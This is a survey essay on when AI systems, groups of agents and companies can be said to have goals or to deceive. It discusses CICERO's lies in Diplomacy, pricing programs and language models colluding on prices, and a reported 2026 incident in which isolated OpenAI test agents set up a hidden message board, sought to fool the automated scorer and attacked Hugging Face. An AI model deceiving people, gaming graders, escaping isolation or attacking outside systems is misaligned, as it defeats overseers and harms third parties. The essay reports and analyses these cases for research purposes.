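If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and a mouse that wants cheese may behave like one that doesn't. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what the mouse would do if there were cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' method might handle some examples like this, because it takes into account what the system can achieve.

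They also point out that "wanting cheese" is vague. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece. It may want to eat it now, save it for later, or just stop being hungry. Any goal described by a list of conditions can be narrowed by adding another condition. We can answer some of these questions with further experiments, such as swapping in a different kind of cheese, much as we asked what the drug firm would do if a clear format sold better.

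Other questions may have no answer. Smith and colleagues describe someone who arrives at work and realises that he has left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, but he still believes that it is at home. Similarly, it can be a fact that a mouse wants cheese even if there is no fact about whether it wants mozzarella.

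Another argument concerns two mice that can see each other. What each should do depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. That is a serious practical problem for measuring goals in a large group of AI agents. But it doesn't seem to make those goals a matter of opinion, since we don't usually conclude that about the best opening move in chess, which nobody can calculate either.

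Their most interesting example is a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They take it to show that a goal can depend partly on the world outside the system. But if we put yellow soap in the maze and the mouse went for it just as eagerly, it would be more accurate to say that the mouse had been after yellow things and had found cheese because the cheese was yellow. Similarly, the drug firm is after sales and misleads doctors because doing so increases sales.

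These arguments show that we have to choose a description before we can measure anything, but that doesn't make the result subjective. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, but two people using the same ruler should get the same answer. Results that Arghal and colleagues cite suggest that how much we can learn about an agent's goal also depends on the circumstances. Amin and Singh (2016) showed that an experimenter who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, if the agent sees everything relevant and always acts optimally, among other strong assumptions. Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved that we can learn less when the agent's picture of the world is inaccurate or when conditions change. We also have to assume something about the agent's competence, because an agent with the opposite goal that always failed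 would behave identically.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using existing measures as tools if researchers make the assumptions clear, but they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations with many agents, looking for features such as persistence. This may well be useful, but it also involves inferring goals from behaviour, so it has most of the same limits.

### When false beliefs count as deception

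In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, an AI system can deceive without having a goal of producing false beliefs, or even literally having beliefs and goals.

One of Park and colleagues' main examples is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Playing as France, CICERO first agreed with Germany to trick England. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that CICERO can't have just changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise. In another game, CICERO went offline for ten minutes and later told a player that it had been on the phone to its girlfriend.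 It may just have been writing what a human player might write. Their definition doesn't require us to know whether it was, so long as such messages are part of a pattern that helps CICERO win.

By this definition, the drug firm deceives doctors in versions 2 and 3, where their false beliefs are a means to sales. It doesn't deceive them in version 1, because misleading doctors doesn't make the format cheaper. The results were the same under Krstić's functional analysis.

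Thormann objects that definitions based only on behaviour count some honest mistakes as deception. In one example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she tells John that it is Tuesday when it is Monday. He makes fun of her, and she shows him the phone to stop him. She has caused a false belief in pursuit of a goal, but she hasn't deceived him. Thormann's AI example is a language model that has wrongly learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user asks about the emoji, the model replies that it exists and links to one of the forums, because users like answers with sources.

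Thormann directs these examples at two other definitions, and Park and colleagues can partly avoid them because they require false beliefs to be *systematic*, and one mistake about an emoji is not a pattern. But a system can also be systematically mistaken. Park and colleagues count language models' tendency to repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, as an example of deception. If a model has learned this from its training text and represents it as true, it seems to be mistaken rather than deceptive.

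Thormann's solution is to look for states that do some of the work of beliefs and desires without requiring a mind. A system has such states if they work together to cause behaviour that would bring about what it "desires" if what it "believes" were true. It must also be possible to change either state separately and get different behaviour. A thermostat has them, though only about temperature, whereas a table has none. A system strategically deceives someone if it

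- causes her to believe something false, or keeps her from believing the truth,
- itself represents the truth, and
- does this because it has a desire-like state directed at her false belief and a belief-like state that its behaviour will produce it.

This excludes Mary and the model with the seahorse. It also excludes the drug firm and its report-writing model, since neither keeps track of what doctors believe. Thormann thinks the distinction matters for safety because a system that tracks people's beliefs can adapt its deception to each person. He expects a system that doesn't track beliefs to deceive only by reflex or with less systematic falsehoods.

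The firm in version 3 is at least a partial counterexample. It has no representation of anybody's beliefs, yet when the regulator bans one misleading format, it uses sales figures to find another that works. But it needs several quarters to adapt, and it cannot adapt to a particular doctor during a conversation. Thormann is probably right that a system would need something like a representation of the doctor's beliefs to do that.

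Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, avoids having to choose a single dividing line. A system is minimally capable of deception if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals, where having a goal means only that the goal helps to explain and predict what the system does. Dung then compares systems on five dimensions:

- skilfulness,
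- learning,
- deceptive inclination,
- explicitness, which concerns whether the system explicitly represents what it is doing, and
- situational awareness.

On this account, the drug firm in version 3 might count as fairly skilful but not at all explicit, while a clumsy liar would be explicit but not skilful. This is more informative than calling both deceptive, but it doesn't by itself deal with Thormann's examples of mistakes. According to Thormann, Dung agrees that if a system has beliefs, they matter more than whether its behaviour serves its goals in determining whether it is deceptive. To apply that to a language model, we need to know what the model believes.

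### Why a dog is easier to understand

If we know what an animal wants and what it does, we can often work out what it believes. A dog that walks past a sausage on a low table probably hasn't noticed it. Smith and colleagues explain that this works because we have a good idea of an animal's basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing. We know neither the beliefs nor the drives of a language model, so many combinations of the two will fit the same behaviour.

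A model's beliefs are also much easier to change. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's language model, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so that it was not lying when it gave the wrong name.

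Other prompts produce something more like acting. In one test, a model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and has a reason to lie to the president about a security breach. Gemini's reply described its own posture and expression, as in a novel. After prompts from the same set of tests, the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, and it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again. An experimenter who wants to know how a model behaves when it believes something therefore has to find out whether a prompt has changed its beliefs or only given it a part to play.

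The best evidence that a person is lying is often that she acts against what she says. A man who tells everyone that the ice is safe but walks around the lake probably doesn't believe it. A model that only produces text has no separate actions to compare with its words. If it says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, it isn't clear which it believes, if either. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that use software tools, since these can act against what they say.

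Language models' goals are no more stable than their beliefs. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that language models may change their behaviour in response to irrelevant features of a prompt, and suggests that we have more reason to call a system an agent if it pursues coherent goals across many environments. Ward finds the evidence that current models meet this and other conditions for personhood "surprisingly inconclusive".

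In some respects, though, models are easier to study than dogs. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times with one word changed. They can also examine its internal states and read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Smith and colleagues say that when 2025 models deceived in complicated ways, their written reasoning usually included the intention to do so. But this reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and labelling examples only by what models write would count any unwritten deception as honesty.

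## Groups of AI agents

A model's written reasoning may show what that model is trying to do but little about what several models bring about together. Each may pursue an ordinary aim, while the outcome depends on how their choices interact. Economists were studying this problem in simple pricing programs before anyone used language models to set prices.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

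Two firms that sell similar products can each win customers by charging a little less than the other. Prices therefore fall to the competitive level, where neither firm would gain by changing its price alone. Both firms would earn more if they both charged more.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs could learn to keep prices above that level when nobody had told them to. They used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and keeps its results in a table. Two programs each set the price for one firm and had 15 prices to choose from. Each remembered only the two prices from the previous round, which could combine in 225 ways, so its table had $225\times15=3{,}375$ entries. An entry estimates how much the firm will earn in the long run if it charges a particular price after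 a particular pair of prices. After every round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(\text{profit}+\delta\,Q_{\text{best}}).$$

Here $Q_{\text{best}}$ is the highest entry for the situation the program now faces, $\alpha$ sets how fast new results replace old ones, and $\delta$ is the weight the program gives to future earnings. The programs started by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to whichever price had the highest entry. They could not communicate and began with no information about the market.

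Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and nearly all of them settled into stable behaviour. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit, the programs averaged between 0.7 and 0.9. Groups of three or four programs scored lower than pairs but still kept prices well above the competitive level.

The high prices lasted because cutting them didn't pay. If one program cut its price, the other did too, and prices then climbed gradually back. Suppose each firm earns 10 a round when both prices are high and 6 when both are low, and a firm that undercuts its rival earns 14 for one round. If three rounds of low prices follow, the firm gains 4 and then loses 4 three times. With $\delta=0.95$, the value in the main experiment, those losses count for

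$$4\,(0.95+0.95^2+0.95^3)\approx10.8,$$

which is much more than the gain. With $\delta=0.35$ they count for only about 2.1, so undercutting pays. (The profits here are invented.) In the experiment, the score fell to 0.16 at $\delta=0.35$, and as much as 0.12 of that could arise just because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive one. Scores were also low when the programs had no memory of past prices, since they could not then respond to a cut.

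### Whether this is collusion

High prices alone do not prove collusion. Waltman and Kaymak reported in 2008 that similar programs colluded by restricting output, but the programs restricted it even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to the future. Such programs cannot punish a rival, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that they had failed to learn their best strategy. A pricing system can also charge too much because it ignores competitors when it estimates how customers respond to prices.

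Definitions differ on whether such mistakes count as collusion. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic collusion as independent programs learning to "exhibit or even sustain" prices above the competitive level, which could include high prices set by mistake. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices high.

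Calvano and colleagues checked whether their programs were making mistakes by working out the best reply to each program's final strategy. At the setting they studied most closely, both programs were playing the best reply in about half the sessions, and on average a program gave up only 0.2 per cent of its payoff by not doing so. This makes it hard to dismiss the result as a failure to learn, although learning does seem to explain some details. When $\delta$ fell below 0.35, profits rose slightly again, which economic theory does not predict, and they think this is because $\delta$ also affects how fast the programs learn. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, so it is unclear how soon real firms would see the same result.

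Even if this is collusion, it doesn't follow that the pair of programs has a goal. Each program's goal is its own firm's profit, and a high price is a means to that, because the program would undercut its rival if undercutting paid better. To test for a collective agent, as Jørgensen and colleagues do, we can ask whether the pair also behaves like a single agent that wants the two firms' total profit. After a price cut, such an agent would go straight back to high prices, since a price war costs both firms money. It would also keep prices high however little it cared about the future. The programs do neither, so we predict them better by treating each as pursuing its own firm's profit, with its rival's extra profit as a side effect.

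### What language models add

Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model can describe its reasons. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues say they were the first to study experimentally whether language models reach high prices without being told to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products. The models remembered earlier rounds but could not message one another, and they still divided the market, with firms specialising in different products. The paper also describes a study in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited biases in AI shopping assistants. Consumers lost out, although the platforms and sellers had not agreed on anything.

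In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine language models set prices in markets with two or three sellers and compared the models' behaviour with their written reasoning. The most collusive model correctly reported that it intended to cooperate, but its reasoning did not match the structure of its decisions. The model whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that reading models' reasoning is not enough to guard against collusion.

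If a model accurately reports that it intends to cooperate on prices, it is aiming at high prices, and they are the members' goal even on an intention-based account. A table of numbers can settle into the same pricing pattern without aiming at it. Two markets with identical prices may therefore differ in whether high prices are their members' goal.

### What a group carries beyond its members

A group would be a better candidate for having a goal of its own if its next step depended on how its members' choices combine, in a way that no single member's choice reveals. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for such groups using a guessing game. Each agent in a group of ten names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they are told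 only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose the target is 75 and ten agents each guess 10. The total is 100, so they hear "too high". If they all drop to 5, the total is 50 and they hear "too low". They can't win by all guessing the same number, because the total will always be a multiple of ten. They could win if five of them dropped to 5 and the others stayed at 10, but they have no way to discuss who should move.

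Riedl ran 200 groups of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents got only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also got a character with a name, occupation and personality. In the third condition, each agent got a character and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The measure he uses is *synergy*, the information that several things provide only jointly. If you toss two fair coins, neither coin by itself tells you anything about whether they match, but the two together settle it. One of his tests for synergy in a group is

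$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is how far the group's total is from the target in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target. $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces our uncertainty about $B$. If $S$ is positive, the group's current error tells us more about its next error than we get by adding up what each agent's guess tells us. When agents carry the same information, the sum counts it several times and can make $S$ negative, so Riedl also measured synergy in pairs of agents. He compared the results with scrambled data, in which he had mixed up which agent made which guess or shifted the agents' guesses in time so that they no longer lined up.

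He found synergy in all three conditions. The evidence comes from combining the groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of them gave a significant result individually on the test above, less than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. A different measure, of how well any three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error, was close to zero in the plain and persona conditions and clearly positive when agents had to think about the others. Agents in that condition also settled most often into distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others.

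The three conditions had similar success rates, and groups with more synergy were more successful only when their members also carried overlapping information, which Riedl interprets as alignment on a common goal. Thinking about others could even hinder the agents. When Riedl repeated the experiment with the reasoning model Qwen3, some agents got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own strategies with the group's feedback.

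Synergy does not show that a group has a goal, because it does not measure what the members' behaviour is directed at. The plain groups had synergy, but their members' guesses, taken together, gave almost no information about where the group was heading. Riedl describes synergy as a structural property that also arises in very simple systems, including models of contagion, and warns against treating it as evidence of sophisticated cognition.

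The instructions gave every member of each group the goal of hitting the target. Nobody had asked the members to divide into roles, and in some groups perhaps no agent intended to. If the roles helped, they were an unplanned means to a goal the members already had, rather like the chess program's discovered attacks.

### The Hugging Face incident

Riedl's agents could not communicate with one another. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents that it had also meant to isolate from one another. Each had a task from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

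The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and those who found the message board began working on a method that would make the automated scorer pass all of them. They believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. Many hoped to find out at Hugging Face how this check worked. METR believes OpenAI was not running such a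 check at all.

The investigators asked an AI system to list the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
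| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the software in their own task reset | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

METR also inferred a common purpose from how the agents worked together. The agents divided the work into projects, gave one another assignments and set up rules for vetoing risky steps. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn from the results.

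These conclusions are provisional. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR worries that it may have made them seem more coordinated than they were. The investigators also did not have time to check the motives in the table closely.

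### Why this is a contrast case

The drug firm misleads doctors although no employee intends to. The agents that carried out the attack at Hugging Face did intend it. They planned it, gave reasons for it and often acknowledged that it was outside their task. One went ahead because its task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it". Although nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack, just as no employee of the drug firm intends to mislead doctors, the agents had a detailed picture of what they were trying to do. Nothing at the drug firm represents the doctors' false beliefs. We even have to cite one of the agents' own false beliefs to explain why they looked for information about a check that apparently did not exist.

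An intention-based account therefore covers the attack, which the agents intended as a means to passing their tests. On 4 July, before the main message board existed, agents also used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that it broke down, and OpenAI began a security investigation. This was probably a side effect, because an investigation could only hinder agents that were trying to cheat.

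It is harder to say whether the agents shared a goal or each just wanted to pass its own test. Some exchanges fit Gilbert's account of joint commitment. One agent promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to honour its commitment, much as the walker in Gilbert's example might complain to a companion who stops halfway. The reluctant agent mentioned fairness in its reasoning and appears to have decided to go ahead.

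The sacrifices are weaker evidence than they look, because many volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their computing budgets, and some volunteers thought the scorer would reject them whatever they did. One agent that still had a large budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too great. So at least some agents cared about the group's project but put their own results first.

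### Groups made of copies

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) asks how many agents such a group contains. It imagines a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. The eighteen instances could count as one agent, since they start out identical, or as eighteen, since each has its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues want to sort AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can give those units incentives.

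To sort copies in this way, we need to know whether they share one goal or each have a similar goal of their own. Copies can describe their goals in the same words and still be rivals. If each copy wants "my test" to succeed, it has no reason to give up its own chance so that another copy can succeed. It may have such a reason if it wants as many copies as possible to succeed.

Agreement among copies of a model is poor evidence that they share a goal. METR found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack. But if a model has a 90 per cent chance of reacting to a piece of news in a certain way, about 480 of 533 copies will react that way even if they never communicate about it. These 533 were also not typical copies, since agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Two agents thought of setting up a personal mailbox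 on the board within hours of each other, apparently independently. A later agent provides better evidence of influence, because it looked at another agent's mailbox, noted the new convention and copied it.

Division of labour is better evidence, because identical agents with the same information would tend to do the same thing. The coordinating agent at OpenAI reported "too many duplicate efforts" and assigned different jobs. But copies can also start to behave differently without any plan. The two programs in each of Calvano and colleagues' sessions had the same design and faced the same conditions, but they settled on a single constant price in little more than a quarter of sessions. In the others, their prices differed from each other, moved in cycles, or did both.

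One could also run each copy alone, with the same task and information. If the outcome is the same, similar individual goals are enough to explain it. Such goals probably explain why so many agents at OpenAI tried to cheat, since agents began trying before they found one another. But similar goals don't explain everything the agents achieved, because some of the experiments required one agent to fail while others watched.

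Replacing some of the copies with a different model would show how much the group's behaviour depends on their being alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that studies of pricing agents usually assume identical or nearly identical agents. In its model, high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient one has more to gain from undercutting. A group that broke up after such a change might still have had a goal before it, since human groups also break up when their members change. But if quite different models took over the replaced copies' jobs and pursued the same outcome, the agents' common origin would not explain it. The group in the attack was slightly mixed, because about 5 per cent of its agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI built both models and may have trained them in similar ways.

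The most direct test is to put the group's result in conflict with a member's own. Suppose the drug firm gives each of its ten offices a copy of the same report-writing model, and all ten write misleading reports. The copies could simply share a habit. Now suppose head office makes one copy write clear reports, and its sales fall. If each copy cares only about its own office's bonus, the other nine have no reason to help. If they pursue the firm's total sales, they should try to make up the loss, even if their own offices lose the bonus. Those offices must have had a chance of winning the bonus, or they would give up nothing by helping. We would also have to rule out that each copy had separately learned to care about the firm's total, as each of Riedl's agents had instructions to care about the group's. Running the copies separately would help, because a copy that had learned this would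 give up its bonus for the firm even if it had never had contact with the others.

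## How people and courts attribute aims to organisations

Jurors and newspaper readers judge what an organisation was trying to do from an account of what it did, since they can't rerun the events with its members kept apart. Psychologists have studied how people make these judgements.

### Moving shapes and an imaginary company

People see purpose on very little evidence. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes a red circle that moves towards a green one. If the green circle moves off before the red one reaches it, viewers can't help thinking that the red circle wants to catch the green one. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people describe a film of moving triangles and a circle in similar terms.

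Bloom and Veres (1999), in *The Perceived Intentionality of Groups*, tested whether people ascribe goals to groups of moving shapes as they do to single shapes. Some participants watched films of single shapes, and others watched films in which groups replaced them. In two control conditions, the groups did not move in a structured way. In the condition that most encouraged participants to see goals, they ascribed them to groups as much as to single shapes. This suggests that people can ascribe goals to a group of objects as well as to a single object.

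People can attribute aims to an organisation without attributing feelings to it. Knobe and Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about Consciousness*, asked people how natural various sentences about a company called Acme Corp. sounded. People accepted sentences in which Acme intended to release a product or wanted to change its image, but found it much odder to say that Acme was experiencing great joy or getting depressed. Critics have pointed out that some of the sentences also differed in other ways. For example, one said that Acme was upset about a court ruling, while the sentence it was compared with said only that Acme was feeling upset.

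Neither study shows that groups have goals. The triangles in Heider and Simmel's film had no goals, although the film's makers did. A sentence can also sound natural without anyone taking it literally, such as "the sun is trying to come out."

### Attitudes that no member has

When people say that a company wants something, they may just mean that its members do. In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) tested this on 116 students and faculty at Yale, who each read eight short stories. In one, a community association is choosing music for an event. Some members want punk and can't stand classical, others want classical and dislike punk, and the association settles on classic rock. In another, an organisation builds a space shuttle, but nobody in it works on every part.

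Four of the stories were like these. In the other four, the members shared an attitude that the group might lack. In one, the members of a group that campaigned against the death penalty set up a separate society, with exactly the same members, to discuss American history.

After each story, some participants rated whether the group had a certain attitude or piece of knowledge, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 7 ("yes"). Others rated whether any member had it, or whether each member did. In stories like the one about the association, people agreed more when asked about the group than about the members, and their ratings for the group were significantly above the midpoint. In stories like the one about the history society, the pattern was reversed.

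The ordinary concept therefore seems to be non-summative, as Gilbert's example of two committees with identical members suggests. It is less clear what people were ascribing to the association, because someone who agrees that it "prefers" classic rock may mean only that it chose classic rock.

Jenkins and colleagues also scanned people's brains while they read about the mental states of individuals and groups, or predicted what they would do. In the regions people use to think about other minds, the researchers found no difference in activity between individuals and groups. This suggests that people think about groups much as they think about individuals, though the scans may have missed a difference. The study did not test whether groups have minds.

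*The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* reports that when people attribute a mind to a group, they may attribute less of a mind to its members. A regulator who describes a drug firm as scheming should therefore check that she hasn't become less curious about what its employees knew.

### Side effects that people call intentional

In 2003 Joshua Knobe found that people are more willing to say someone caused a side effect intentionally if it is bad. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, repeated his experiment with a company's board in place of a person. Some participants read that the board hears a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The board replies that it doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as it can. In the version other participants read, the programme helps the environment, and the board is equally indifferent.

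People might have been thinking of the individual board members, so in another experiment Michael and Szigeti removed the board's reply and added that every member had personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but the board had adopted it anyway. The table shows how many participants said the board had intentionally harmed or helped the environment.

| Story | Harms the environment | Helps the environment |
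|---|---|---|
| The board says it cares only about profit | 97% | 21% |
| Every member opposed the programme | 76% | 23% |

The first row comes from 65 people and the second from 102. Michael and Szigeti conclude that ordinary people are collectivists about group intentions. They accept that ordinary people may be wrong, but think anyone who says only individuals have intentions can no longer appeal to common sense and must explain why so many people are mistaken.

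That seems fair, but the same results make "intentionally" a poor guide to goals. In the first row, the board's purpose in both stories is profit. If participants had been reporting the board's aim, they should have given the same answer to both. They seem to use the word partly to express disapproval.

We also can't infer from the stories what people would say about the drug firm, because the board knew about the harm. *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents* (Malle, 2010) describes experiments by Malle and Knobe on what people normally require before they call a person's action intentional. The person must want an outcome, believe the action will lead to it, intend to act, be aware of carrying out that intention, and have enough skill that success isn't just luck. If people hold companies to the same standard, they should say that the drug firm did not mislead doctors intentionally,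 since nobody there was aware of doing so. But the board's case shows that people don't always require a desire for the outcome, so they might not require awareness either.

Experiments like these can show which concept people use and how strictly they apply it, but not whether the drug firm meets the concept's conditions, because that depends on how the firm works. If people would call the firm's conduct intentional whatever a researcher told them about how it worked, we would learn something about their attitude to drug firms.

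### Adding up what employees know

Courts have to decide whether a company had a guilty state of mind, because many offences require one and a company can commit them. Under the traditional rule in British criminal law, Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, only the acts of someone who represents the company's "controlling mind and will" count as the company's own for such offences. In practice that means a few directors and senior managers. Under this rule, the drug firm did not intend to mislead doctors in any of the three versions, because no director intended it.

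A large company can easily avoid liability under such a rule, since its directors may know little about its daily work. An American court dealt with part of this problem in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any customer who withdrew more than $10,000 in cash in a day. On 31 occasions, one customer presented several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000 but together for more, and the bank filed no reports.

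The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew, so that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another a second part and another a third, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and should not escape liability because the people in one compartment didn't know what the people in another were doing.

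Suppose a designer at the drug firm knows that the front page of its reports leaves out the patients who dropped out of the trials, and a sales representative knows that most doctors read only the front page. Neither has thought about it any further, but together they know enough to work out that doctors are being misled. A court applying the rule could add up their knowledge and hold that the firm knew doctors were being misled. If nobody at the firm had any idea how doctors read the reports, the court could not reach that conclusion by adding up what employees knew.

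Adding up what the designer and the representative know would give the same result in all three versions, since they might know the same things whether the firm keeps the format for its price or its sales. This method therefore can't distinguish an aim from a foreseen side effect. At most, it shows that the firm foresaw the outcome, as the strategic bomber foresees civilian deaths without aiming at them.

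### Why intentions don't add up

The offence in the bank's case also required the bank to have broken the rule wilfully. The jury could find this if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an organisation had shown flagrant indifference to its duties. The judge did not tell them to find it by combining the mental states of employees who were each innocent.

Later American courts have mostly been reluctant to combine employees' innocent states of mind into a guilty one for the company. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the government accused a contractor of hiding its conflicts of interest. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected a jury instruction that allowed jurors to add up what different employees knew. It objected that a company could then be liable for fraud based on pieces of innocent knowledge held by people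 who had never been in contact. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), another appeals court held that in a securities fraud case, courts must look at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved the statement at issue.

It is reasonable to treat intent differently from knowledge, because intentions don't combine the way pieces of knowledge do. Pieces of knowledge are about the same world, so anyone who put them together could draw the conclusion. But if one employee intends to save paper, another to finish by Friday and a third to win the bonus, no further intention follows from theirs. The drug firm also has no procedure, like the board's vote on buying a rival, that could turn these intentions into a policy about doctors.

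However, a prosecutor doesn't always have to name the guilty person. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), a third appeals court imagined that General Motors had announced sales of a million sport utility vehicles when it had actually sold none. One could infer, without knowing who was responsible, that the company was lying, because somebody well informed must have approved such a dramatic announcement. This makes it easier to prove that someone intended to deceive, but someone must still have intended it, and at the drug firm the inference would be false.

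### Intention in a company's systems

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant argues that a company's intentions show in its systems of conduct, policies and practices. She calls this theory *systems intentionality* and sets it out in *The Culpable Corporate Mind* (2023). A system is an organised way of doing something. If a company adopts one and keeps running it, we can treat the purpose of such a system as evidence of what the company intends. We don't need to find a manager who had the whole plan in mind.

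In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered a college whose students could take out government loans for their fees. Recruiters sometimes signed up people who were unsuitable or didn't understand that they would owe money. The college used to guard against this by telephoning new students and by withdrawing inactive ones before they became liable for the fees. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards. It earned more, and many people ended up with debts for courses they never really took. The competition regulator sued the college and won.

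The High Court dismissed the appeals, and Justice Edelman discussed Bant's model favourably in his own reasons. But the result did not depend on the model. The college had broken a law against unconscionable conduct, and a court can find a company's conduct unconscionable without finding that the company intended any harm. People at the college also knew the risks when they decided to remove the safeguards. The decision gives Bant's theory some support from Australia's highest court, but it doesn't establish that Australian courts will find an intention in a system that nobody understands.

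In version 1 of the drug firm case, the system is for producing reports cheaply. It would work just as well if no doctor were misled, so we can't infer an intention to mislead from it. In versions 2 and 3, the system is for finding formats that sell. Whether the firm also intends to mislead doctors depends on how we describe what it adopted. It adopted a rule for rewarding sales, and the rule happens to select misleading reports. A court might say the firm also adopted the reports, since it used them for years, and that they sell medicines only by misleading doctors. This is roughly the earlier disagreement over whether misleading doctors is a means that belongs to the firm or only to the practice.

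A closer parallel to the college would be a firm that used to test its reports on a panel of doctors, and abolished the panel because the reports that passed were selling badly. Abolishing the panel would be much better evidence of an intention to mislead than the bonus scheme is. It would also be hard to do without somebody at the firm noticing the panel's purpose.

Bant's theory has an advantage over the search for a controlling mind because a company can't avoid a finding of intention by keeping its directors ignorant. Courts can also apply it by examining manuals, bonus rules and sales records. But they risk finding too many intentions, just as people who use Beer's rule find too many purposes. To avoid that, a court has to ask what the company would do if circumstances were different, which is the same kind of counterfactual question others ask when attributing goals.

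### Whether an organisation can be blamed

We may want to blame a firm even if we can't find anyone in it who is guilty. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, repeats Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List calls such a shortfall a *responsibility gap*. He expects AI systems to create more of these gaps, because a system may do harm even if its developers, owners and operators have all been careful.

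It would be convenient to fill the gap by blaming the company or the AI system itself. List points out that this doesn't show that we may, since we can't blame a hurricane just because there is nobody else to blame. He proposes three conditions that something has to meet before we can hold it responsible:

- Moral agency: it is an agent that can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
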